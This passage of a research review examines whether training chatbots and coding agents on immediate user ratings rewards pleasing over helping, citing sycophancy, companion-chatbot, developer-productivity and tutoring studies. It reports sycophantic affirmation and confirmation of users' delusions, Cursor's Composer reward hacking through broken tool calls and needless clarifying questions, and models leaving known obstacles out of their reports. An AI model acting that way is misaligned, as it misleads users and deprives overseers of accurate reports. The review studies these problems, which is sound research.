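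The preference for the affirming chatbot was modest. Given the spread of ratings implied by the confidence interval for the live chats, one participant's rating of the affirming chatbot would be higher than another's rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36. With β = 0.2, training would multiply the ratio of affirming to critical replies by exp(0.36/0.2), or about 6. This is a rough illustration because participants rated only one chatbot each, but a preference that is hard to see in individual ratings could have a large effect on a trained model. Cheng and colleagues think that optimizing for satisfaction has probably already shifted models toward appeasement, though they did not train a model to test this.

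### What people intended and what they did

Participants reported their willingness to repair the relationship immediately after they read the advice or finished the chat. Nobody checked a month later whether they had apologized or whether the relationship had improved. The closest measure to behavior was the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming advice. The difference is large, but apologizing is easier in a message written for an experiment than in a real one.

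The experiments also had no neutral condition, such as a group that received no advice. They therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from affirmation making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic.

It is also unclear which participants in the live chats should have apologized. For the hypothetical dilemmas, the researchers at least had the forum's verdict. For the real conflicts, they had only the participant's account, and they had asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid causing distress. Some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right. Still, the chatbot's verdict moved people in whichever direction the researchers had chosen, which is a reason to worry about a chatbot that nearly always gives the same verdict.

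Cheng and colleagues partly explain how this happens. The affirming replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Yet participants often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the second experiment, affirming advice had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective.

### Conversations that could distort a user's judgment

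*Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic study that also searched for expressions of regret, provides evidence from a real product. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, if someone asks whether their partner is manipulative, Claude could distort the person's beliefs by confirming the suspicion after hearing only one side, their values by telling them to put self-protection before communication, or their actions by writing an angry message for them to send.

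A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating for beliefs means Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. For values and actions, it means the user systematically relied on Claude's moral judgment or handed over many of their decisions.

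The sample consisted of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic gives the following rates of severe potential:

| Type of distortion | Severe potential |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. An average over all of a chatbot's traffic would largely hide the problem, because about 40% of conversations involved software.

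These rates are approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, that standard would treat "none" and "mild" as agreement. The study is more useful for comparing topics and describing patterns than for estimating how many people came to harm.

Some users presented ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked for romantic messages, sent what Claude had written and came back for the next one. Claude rarely pressured users. They asked what to do or whether they were wrong, and usually accepted the answer.

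### How users rated these conversations

The researchers took the ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true for beliefs, values and actions, and the pattern was consistent across topics.

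They also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, which they call actualized disempowerment. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 720) showed signs of distorted beliefs and 0.018% (about 270) showed signs of distorted actions. They found no cases of distorted value judgments in that sample, but they found some in the rated conversations.

The share of thumbs up fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. According to Anthropic, the usual rating pattern reverses once people appear to have acted on a conversation.

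The finding is less independent than that description suggests. A transcript often counted as an actualized case because the user had expressed regret in it, and someone who has just told Claude that they regret its advice will tend to give a thumbs down. The low ratings confirm that the classifier found unhappy users, but they do not show how people in general rate advice after following it, because users who were pleased with a message they had sent would not have counted as cases.

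Ratings remained above average when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them. Some of these users had ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or lost money, and most said they still held the beliefs rather than expressing regret. Collecting ratings later would not have corrected this, because the users interpreted the consequences through the beliefs that Claude had encouraged.

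The comparison has other weaknesses. People who click a rating button are not typical users, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Someone looking for reassurance might give a thumbs up more readily than someone fixing a spreadsheet formula, whatever Claude replies. The pattern is consistent across topics, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since people asking about the same topic also want different things.

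The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year. The researchers could not say why, and the trend is not evidence that training on ratings made Claude worse. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or people with simpler complaints may have stopped giving feedback as the models improved. More flattery is not an obvious explanation, because sycophancy declined across generations of Claude, according to Anthropic.

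### Would the reward model make it worse?

*Who's in Charge?* reports a more direct test of whether selecting responses by a preference model's scores would produce more disempowering ones. Anthropic had trained the preference model (also called a reward model) to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering response, for example by asking Claude to confirm a claim or make a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and Opus classified each response as disempowering or not. The researchers then took random subsets of the 32, of increasing size, and picked the response in each subset that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from a larger subset optimizes more strongly for the preference model's score, as stronger training would.

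The preference model did not substantially change the share of disempowering responses, although users' thumbs ratings might have suggested an increase. A comparison with a simulated preference model that always avoided disempowering responses when it could shows that better alternatives were often available.

This is one of the few tests of whether optimization widens the gap in personal advice, and it found no clear widening. It also held the user's question fixed, which the comparison of thumbs ratings could not do. But it tested only selection among existing responses, on artificial prompts, with a preference model that did not learn from users' satisfaction alone. Opus also graded inconsistently, sometimes classifying identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

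### When the same people keep talking to a chatbot

Experiments lasting weeks can show whether an early rating predicts what people think later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot for four weeks. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics.

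The versions differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. To create them, the researchers found a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponded to traits such as humor, claims of personal experience and interest in the user. They then pushed the activations along or against this direction. Unlike a written instruction, this adjustment could be set to a precise strength, and participants could not easily undo it through conversation.

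The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. All figures except the two health scores are points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
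| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement shrank as people's ratings of them fell by 0.17 points per conversation and ratings of the reserved versions rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind used in training overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behavior in the long run.

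The relationship-seeking versions were still 4 points ahead at the end, so the first ratings had ranked the versions correctly by this measure. A developer who waited a month before collecting ratings would have less reason to make a chatbot seek relationships, but no reason to stop. That developer might also mistake growing attachment for success. Over the month, participants became sadder about the end of their conversations, more so with the relationship-seeking versions, even as they felt less understood.

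Despite this attachment, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on their health, good or bad. The confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect over the month was very small. People who had discussed personal matters ended up with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics, although they had found their chatbot more likeable and engaging at first.

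Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning that they became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a reserved one, one more would fit this description. "Dependency" seems a strong word for this, since the increase in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and some may simply have been sorry that the study was ending.

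*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of the effects of sycophancy, with 3,075 participants. One study lasted three weeks. By the end of it, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When they could choose among response styles, a majority still preferred the sycophantic one. They chose it because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

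### Repeated exposure and personalization

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether chatbots appeal to users by remembering them. The 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, a second had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

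As the week went on, participants felt closer to all three versions, found them more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on their advice. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per day, and neither form of personalization changed that rate significantly. Kirk and colleagues had similarly found that giving a chatbot access to past conversations did not affect how engaging or likeable it was.

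Personalization did affect some other outcomes. At first, people were less willing to follow advice from the personalized versions, perhaps because using so much personal information so early seemed presumptuous. The version with a memory also led people to reveal more about themselves as the days passed, although they did not report that their conversations felt more intimate.

After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants became less comfortable asking people if their chatbot had no personalization or had a memory, but not if it used a questionnaire profile. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so competes less with human advisers. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and nobody has tested it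 separately.

The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can show that feelings changed during the week and that personalization was not the main reason, but it cannot show that the conversations alone caused the change. Answering daily questions about one's relationships might also have some effect.

The rising scores complicate any plan to replace immediate ratings with later ones. People rated the chatbot as more useful within five days, which is too soon to tell whether most relationship advice has worked. A rating from the fifth day may partly reflect familiarity, which is one way a chatbot can change the standards people use to judge it.

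People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. *Who's in Charge?* reports that the same experiment found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. That people reported following the advice makes it more plausible that the intentions Cheng and colleagues measured would lead to action, but it does not show what happens to the relationships.

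### Regret and harm

Users who send a message that Claude wrote and then say it wasn't really them are judging the advice by their own standards, while researchers who treat unwillingness to apologize as a harm are applying the researchers' standards. Either judgment can conflict with a high initial rating, but the two support different conclusions.

Regret is better evidence that a rating was wrong by the user's own standards. The customers in the shopping study had stated a requirement, and they felt regret when they learned that the product did not meet it. Personal advice can seldom be tested so clearly, and luck can make it look better or worse than it was. The time regret takes to appear also varies.

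A lack of regret is even harder to interpret. Most users who became convinced that someone was persecuting them had no regrets, so a follow-up survey would count them as satisfied, along with the people who missed GPT-4o.

Outsiders can sometimes settle the question when it concerns facts. If a user stops taking medication because a chatbot has agreed that doctors are lying, an outsider can see that the belief is false, whatever the user's values are. But an outsider who has only the transcript may not know whether a colleague is hostile or a partner is manipulative. A model that judges Claude's advice from the user's account alone lacks the same information Claude lacked when giving it.

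An outsider's judgment about values is harder to justify. Willingness to repair a relationship is usually good, but not for someone whose partner is abusive. A lower score for willingness to repair is therefore a warning about advice that takes the user's side regardless of the facts, but it doesn't prove that a particular user was harmed.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule the ratings?

A person who has had an awful day may want comfort, know that it is only comfort, and give a thumbs up for that reason. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the majority who preferred sycophantic replies said the replies made them feel understood, which is a real benefit. A developer that trains this behavior away because researchers would like to see more apologies replaces the user's idea of a good conversation with its own. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no loss of health that would justify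 denying adults a friendly chatbot.

*Who's in Charge?* partly supports this objection. The paper argues that people must discover their own values, and that even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its judgment for theirs. But it does not treat deference as bad in itself, and it accepts that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer, in which case they accurately record what people want.

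One can correctly reply that a developer has to train a model toward something, and that choosing users' ratings is also a choice on users' behalf. But this shows only that no option is neutral, and a defender of ratings can answer that they at least come from the users.

A high rating for affirming advice often rests on a mistake about what the user received. People who ask whether they were wrong in an argument usually want to know. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many participants believed that the affirming chatbot had given them an objective opinion, when it would have sided with them almost whatever they had done. Suppose a home inspector writes the same glowing report about every house. The buyers are delighted and rate the inspector highly, but giving them more reports like that wouldn't respect their wishes, because they wanted to find out about the house.

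On this view, as in OpenAI's Model Spec, an answer should be judged by how users would respond if they were better informed, in this case about how the chatbot had arrived at it. Someone who wanted comfort could still approve of a comforting answer, but someone who wanted an independent opinion could not approve of automatic agreement. The standard remains the user's own, so this view differs from a claim that experts know best.

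It leaves the developer to guess what users would think, and a developer can guess in its own favor. It also gives less guidance when a user has no clear purpose, or wants both comfort and an honest opinion. But it does not require a chatbot to scold anyone. The chatbot can point out that it has heard only one side and describe how the other person might see the matter. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their results do not show how people would rate such a reply. If people like it nearly as much as approval, much of the conflict between following ratings and giving good advice would disappear.

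### Training against sycophancy without asking users

Anthropic has since tried to change Claude's advice directly. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't.

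Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which users criticized Claude's first answer or supplied many one-sided details. During training, Claude produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them according to the constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. In tests that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and also less often when giving other kinds of advice.

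This suggests that a developer does not have to accept whatever users reward. Anthropic notes, however, that many things changed between the two models, so it cannot attribute the improvement to the new data. The method could also be called paternalistic, because the company's document and model decided which answers were better. Transcripts cannot show whether users made better decisions as a result. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance, which would at least let them report whether it helped them decide better.

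In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should go further and use long-term effects on people to guide training. They review psychological questionnaires that could track loneliness, dependence, confidence in one's own abilities and other outcomes over months. Choosing among these measures raises the disagreement about values again. Some well-being scales measure how satisfied people feel, while others measure growth and purpose, and a chatbot that gently challenges its users might score worse on the first kind and better on the second.

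Mitchell and colleagues also discuss having a model estimate well-being scores from what people write, which would be much cheaper than repeated surveys, but they warn that these estimates are weak and depend on context. If a developer used them as a reward, a model could learn to make users sound well instead of helping them. Questionnaires are more direct, but people drop out of long studies, behave differently when they know someone is recording them, and may not resemble those who never volunteer.

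Random assignment partly solves the problem of changing standards. It lets researchers compare the later judgments of two similar groups, one that used an affirming chatbot and one that used a more candid chatbot. If both groups eventually prefer the candid chatbot, there is a strong case for overruling the first ratings. If each group prefers the chatbot it has grown used to, researchers cannot tell from the ratings alone which group is better off.

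## Code and study help that pleases now and fails later

In programming and schoolwork, people's impressions of AI help can be checked against completion times, bug reports and exam scores, which is seldom possible with personal advice. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Students who practiced mathematics with ChatGPT solved more practice problems but did worse on a later test without it. Studies that tracked AI-written code after projects accepted it have found more mixed results, some of which favor AI.

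None of these studies involved training a model on people's judgments, so they can show that the judgments are misleading but not that training on them makes models worse. The most direct evidence about training comes from the makers of Cursor, a code editor, who have described what their models learned to exploit when trained with users' reactions as the reward.

### Developers who thought they were faster

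*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

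Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but the measured effect was a 19% increase. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers believed that AI had sped them up, even though the working times they logged themselves showed a slowdown. They could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged how AI changed the time a task took.

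A likely reason is that each developer did each task only once, so none could see how long the same task would have taken the other way. A customer in the shopping study, by contrast, could learn that a television was not 8K. Asking the developers later would not have helped, since they gave their final estimate after finishing all the work. A rater with hindsight can take account of what happened but still has to guess what would have happened otherwise.

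With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. Some said the work took less effort, and they may have been right. A person who values that could reasonably prefer to use AI even though it was slower, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

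The developers' estimates also differ from the ratings companies use in training, because they covered a whole period of work rather than single responses. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The trial shows that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them overall, but not that the developers accepted the wrong suggestions.

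### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

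The slowdown is therefore a finding about early 2025 and does not show the current effect of AI. Both newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

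The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR (2025) considered its finding that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their speed more robust than its finding that AI slows them down. The second trial does not retest the finding about estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects the highest estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. Developers' greater enthusiasm may be well founded, but METR's trial no longer provides a reliable measurement to check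 it against.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Programmers can also run the code, and a passed test is often a better proxy for later usefulness than a first impression, but it is still a proxy. A test run happens as soon as the code exists and covers only the cases somebody thought of in advance, so it cannot show whether the code will fail on other inputs or whether the next programmer will be able to change it safely.

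METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares this proxy with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that grades solutions with automated tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

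The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for inconsistency between reviewers, METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so 34% approval would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

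Some of the rejected solutions failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which may make later maintenance harder or may only be a matter of the reviewer's taste. METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work. Newer models might also do better.

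The maintainers judged the code by reading it, before anyone had used it, so METR was comparing one immediate measure with another. It did not follow the code to find out which measure better predicted later problems. The comparison does show that a reward for passing tests leaves out much of what maintainers want. The choice of tests matters too, since the model in the APPS experiment learned to pass only easy ones.

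### Accepted code over the following months

Other researchers have tracked code after a project merged it into its codebase. A merge usually means someone approved the code, so these studies can test whether approval predicts what later happens to AI-written code as well as it does for human-written code.

The most direct test of whether AI use makes code harder to maintain is an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) first had people add a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. They then randomly assigned new developers to extend the resulting programs without AI. The new developers' speed and code quality did not differ significantly between programs written with AI and those written without it. In the first phase, people who used AI finished a median of 30.7% faster. These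 results favor AI assistants, but they concern small additions to one program, and the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents that work largely on their own became common.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) studied coding agents by following 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025 and recording when each line was first changed. They found that at any given moment, a line written by an agent was about 17% less likely to change than a human-written line in the same project (a hazard ratio of 0.83). Code from agents that developers supervised closely, such as Copilot and Codex, survived best.

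That result gives every pull request, or proposed set of changes, equal weight. The difference is no longer significant when every line gets equal weight instead. Rahman and colleagues show why the weighting matters with an invented project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request does.

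A change can add a feature to good code rather than repair bad code, and people may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, therefore sorted changes by purpose. They followed 182 projects for 13 months and ran security scanners on each contribution. The table shows the rate for agents' code divided by the rate for human code.

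| Measure | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any later change | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Corrective changes | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Security fixes | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Reversions | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |
| Security warnings per line | 1.14 | 1.08 to 1.21 |
| Serious security warnings per line | 1.51 | 1.33 to 1.70 |

Agents' code changed about as often as human code, but more of the changes were bug fixes. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines, a small absolute difference. If the projects approved both kinds of code by the same standard, their approval was a somewhat less reliable sign that agents' code wouldn't need bug fixes later.

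Projects that merged more code without review tended to have more trouble with agents' code. For every increase of ten percentage points in unreviewed merges, the rate of later changes to agents' lines, relative to human lines, was about 6% higher. This association was barely significant, and together the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

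The finding about corrections is also less secure than it appears in the table. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied five earlier study designs to its own data. Using Xia and Miller's design, it again found no significant difference in overall changes, but whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on the method used to identify corrections. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed with them about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller had used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and reported a kappa of 0.94, but for only 100 changes labeled by one of them.

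Rahman and colleagues also ran 88 versions of their own analysis, and code from supervised agents almost never appeared to change sooner than human code. For the more autonomous agent Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed earlier changes when the analysis treated every line as independent, but only three did when it accounted for lines in the same project changing together. The claim that agents' code is disposable therefore has little support. Their code plausibly needs more bug fixes, but this is unsettled. The scanner warnings do not depend on how researchers classify later changes, though scanners can raise false alarms.

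*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which compares whole open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, found a clearer difference between early and later effects. Lines added rose by 28.6% on average, but the gain was significant only in the first two months. Warnings from code-checking tools rose by 30.3% and code complexity by 41.6%, and these increases lasted. A team that judged Cursor by its first two months would have seen the extra output but missed much of the increase in warnings and complexity. However, more code usually brings more warnings, so the figures don't show that each line was worse.

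### Practice problems and the test afterwards

Immediate and later results are easier to separate in schoolwork, because a teacher can take the AI away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports an experiment that did this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students practiced mathematics with a version of ChatGPT that answered their questions, some used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and others had no AI. All of them then took a test without AI.

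KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results. The table sets the scores of students without AI at 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor version | 227 | About 100 |

Students who used ordinary ChatGPT scored higher in practice than students without AI, but lower on the test. Practice scores would also have made the tutor version look very successful, although its students learned no more than those who had worked without AI. The scores accurately measured what a student and a chatbot could do together, but they were a poor guide to what the student could do afterwards.

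Students who had used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, even the strongest students, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests in its abstract that students used the chatbot as a crutch. Like METR's developers, they found the work easier with AI, and it seems to have been hard for them to judge what the work would have been like, or what it would have taught them, without it.

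A test without AI is a useful outcome to measure even though students will have AI for the rest of their lives. These exercises were meant to teach a method, and someone who never learned it will struggle to notice when a chatbot gets it wrong. Such a test may be the wrong outcome for skills that people no longer need. FutureEd reports that the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

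The tutor version also shows that the loss is avoidable. Bastani and colleagues did not train a model on students' ratings, so their experiment cannot show whether such training would favor the tutor version. It might not, because a student with homework due in an hour could give a thumbs up to the answer and a thumbs down to the hint.

### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Cursor does train on what its users do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

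0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

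This benefit is real and immediate. A programmer who already knows what to type next can judge a short suggestion well, so acceptance is a more reasonable reward here than a heart or a thumbs up is for advice. But acceptance can't reveal a bug that the programmer overlooks, and Cursor reports no later measure of the code that Tab's users accepted.

### Rewarding edits that stay in the code

Composer, Cursor's agent model, makes larger changes on its own. The post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor releases a version to users, turns their reactions into rewards, and can release an improved version about five hours later. In an A/B test, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner.

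Whether an edit stays in the code is closer to a downstream outcome than whether someone accepts it. But the post does not define how long an edit has to last, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, while the studies of merged code followed lines for months. An edit may also survive because nobody has looked at it closely. The results suggest that training on user behavior can improve a product, though they come from the company that sells it and have no confidence intervals.

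The training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples with broken calls. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. An ordinary failed attempt received a negative reward and became less likely, but a broken call received no penalty, so it became relatively more likely. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

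The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written, so Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Asking is often right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Meta's heart-trained chatbots asked fewer questions instead, so the direction of the error depends on what each reward misses.

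These two cases are direct evidence that training on signals from real users can make a model worse in some respects. The fault lay in how Cursor converted reactions into rewards. Nobody had approved of the broken calls, so the cases are not evidence that users judged badly. The post gives no figure for how many users encountered either problem.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in a simulation, but also harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will notice. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The argument is convincing for a tool call that fails in front of the user, but much weaker for a security flaw that nobody finds until the following year or a tool that feels faster than it is.

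### Obstacles missing from the report

Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think user feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. However, a user who has been away for hours depends more on the agent's account of what happened.

In November 2026, OpenAI found that its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when reporting their work, though they did about as well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz quotes this finding from the models' system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card describes the obstacles as "known", so the models had apparently encountered them and not mentioned them.

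A report that omits the obstacle would probably please a reader who does not know about it, just as simulated users in the booking experiment rated an assistant more highly when it hid an error. But nobody has linked human ratings to the omissions in GPT-6.2. An automatic reward for finishing tasks could also favor reports that sound complete. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, and a shorter report has less room to mention complications. Giving people matched reports with and without the obstacle would at least show which kind they rate more highly.

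## The case for keeping rewards immediate

Many of the remedies discussed so far would reward a model for what happens after its response. Some AI safety researchers argue that this can be more dangerous than basing the reward on an immediate judgment, because a model trained on later results may find ways to produce them that nobody understands or wants. They would keep the reward immediate and have an overseer judge whether an action is a good idea before anyone knows how it turns out.

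### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano described such a system in 2014 and called it an approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would choose the move its overseer thinks best. It has no goal of winning, so a move's consequences affect its choice only through the overseer's judgment.

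Christiano expected immediate rewards to make mistakes less harmful. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the system does mediocre work, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. But the system's decisions can be only as good as the overseer's ability to recognize good ones.

This kind of approval differs from a rating of how pleasing a response is. In the damp-wall example, a user who likes the sealant advice is reacting to the answer. Christiano's overseer would have a few hours to work out what would happen to the wall if someone followed the advice, and need not be the person who hopes to hear that the repair is cheap. But both judgments are forecasts, and a hurried overseer who judged by tone would bring back the problems of ordinary ratings.

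Ratings must also reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, a system is 99% sure that a bridge will hold and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the system crosses despite a 1% chance of collapse. To prevent this, the overseer would have to rate a safe detour close to 1.

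### Cutting off later rewards

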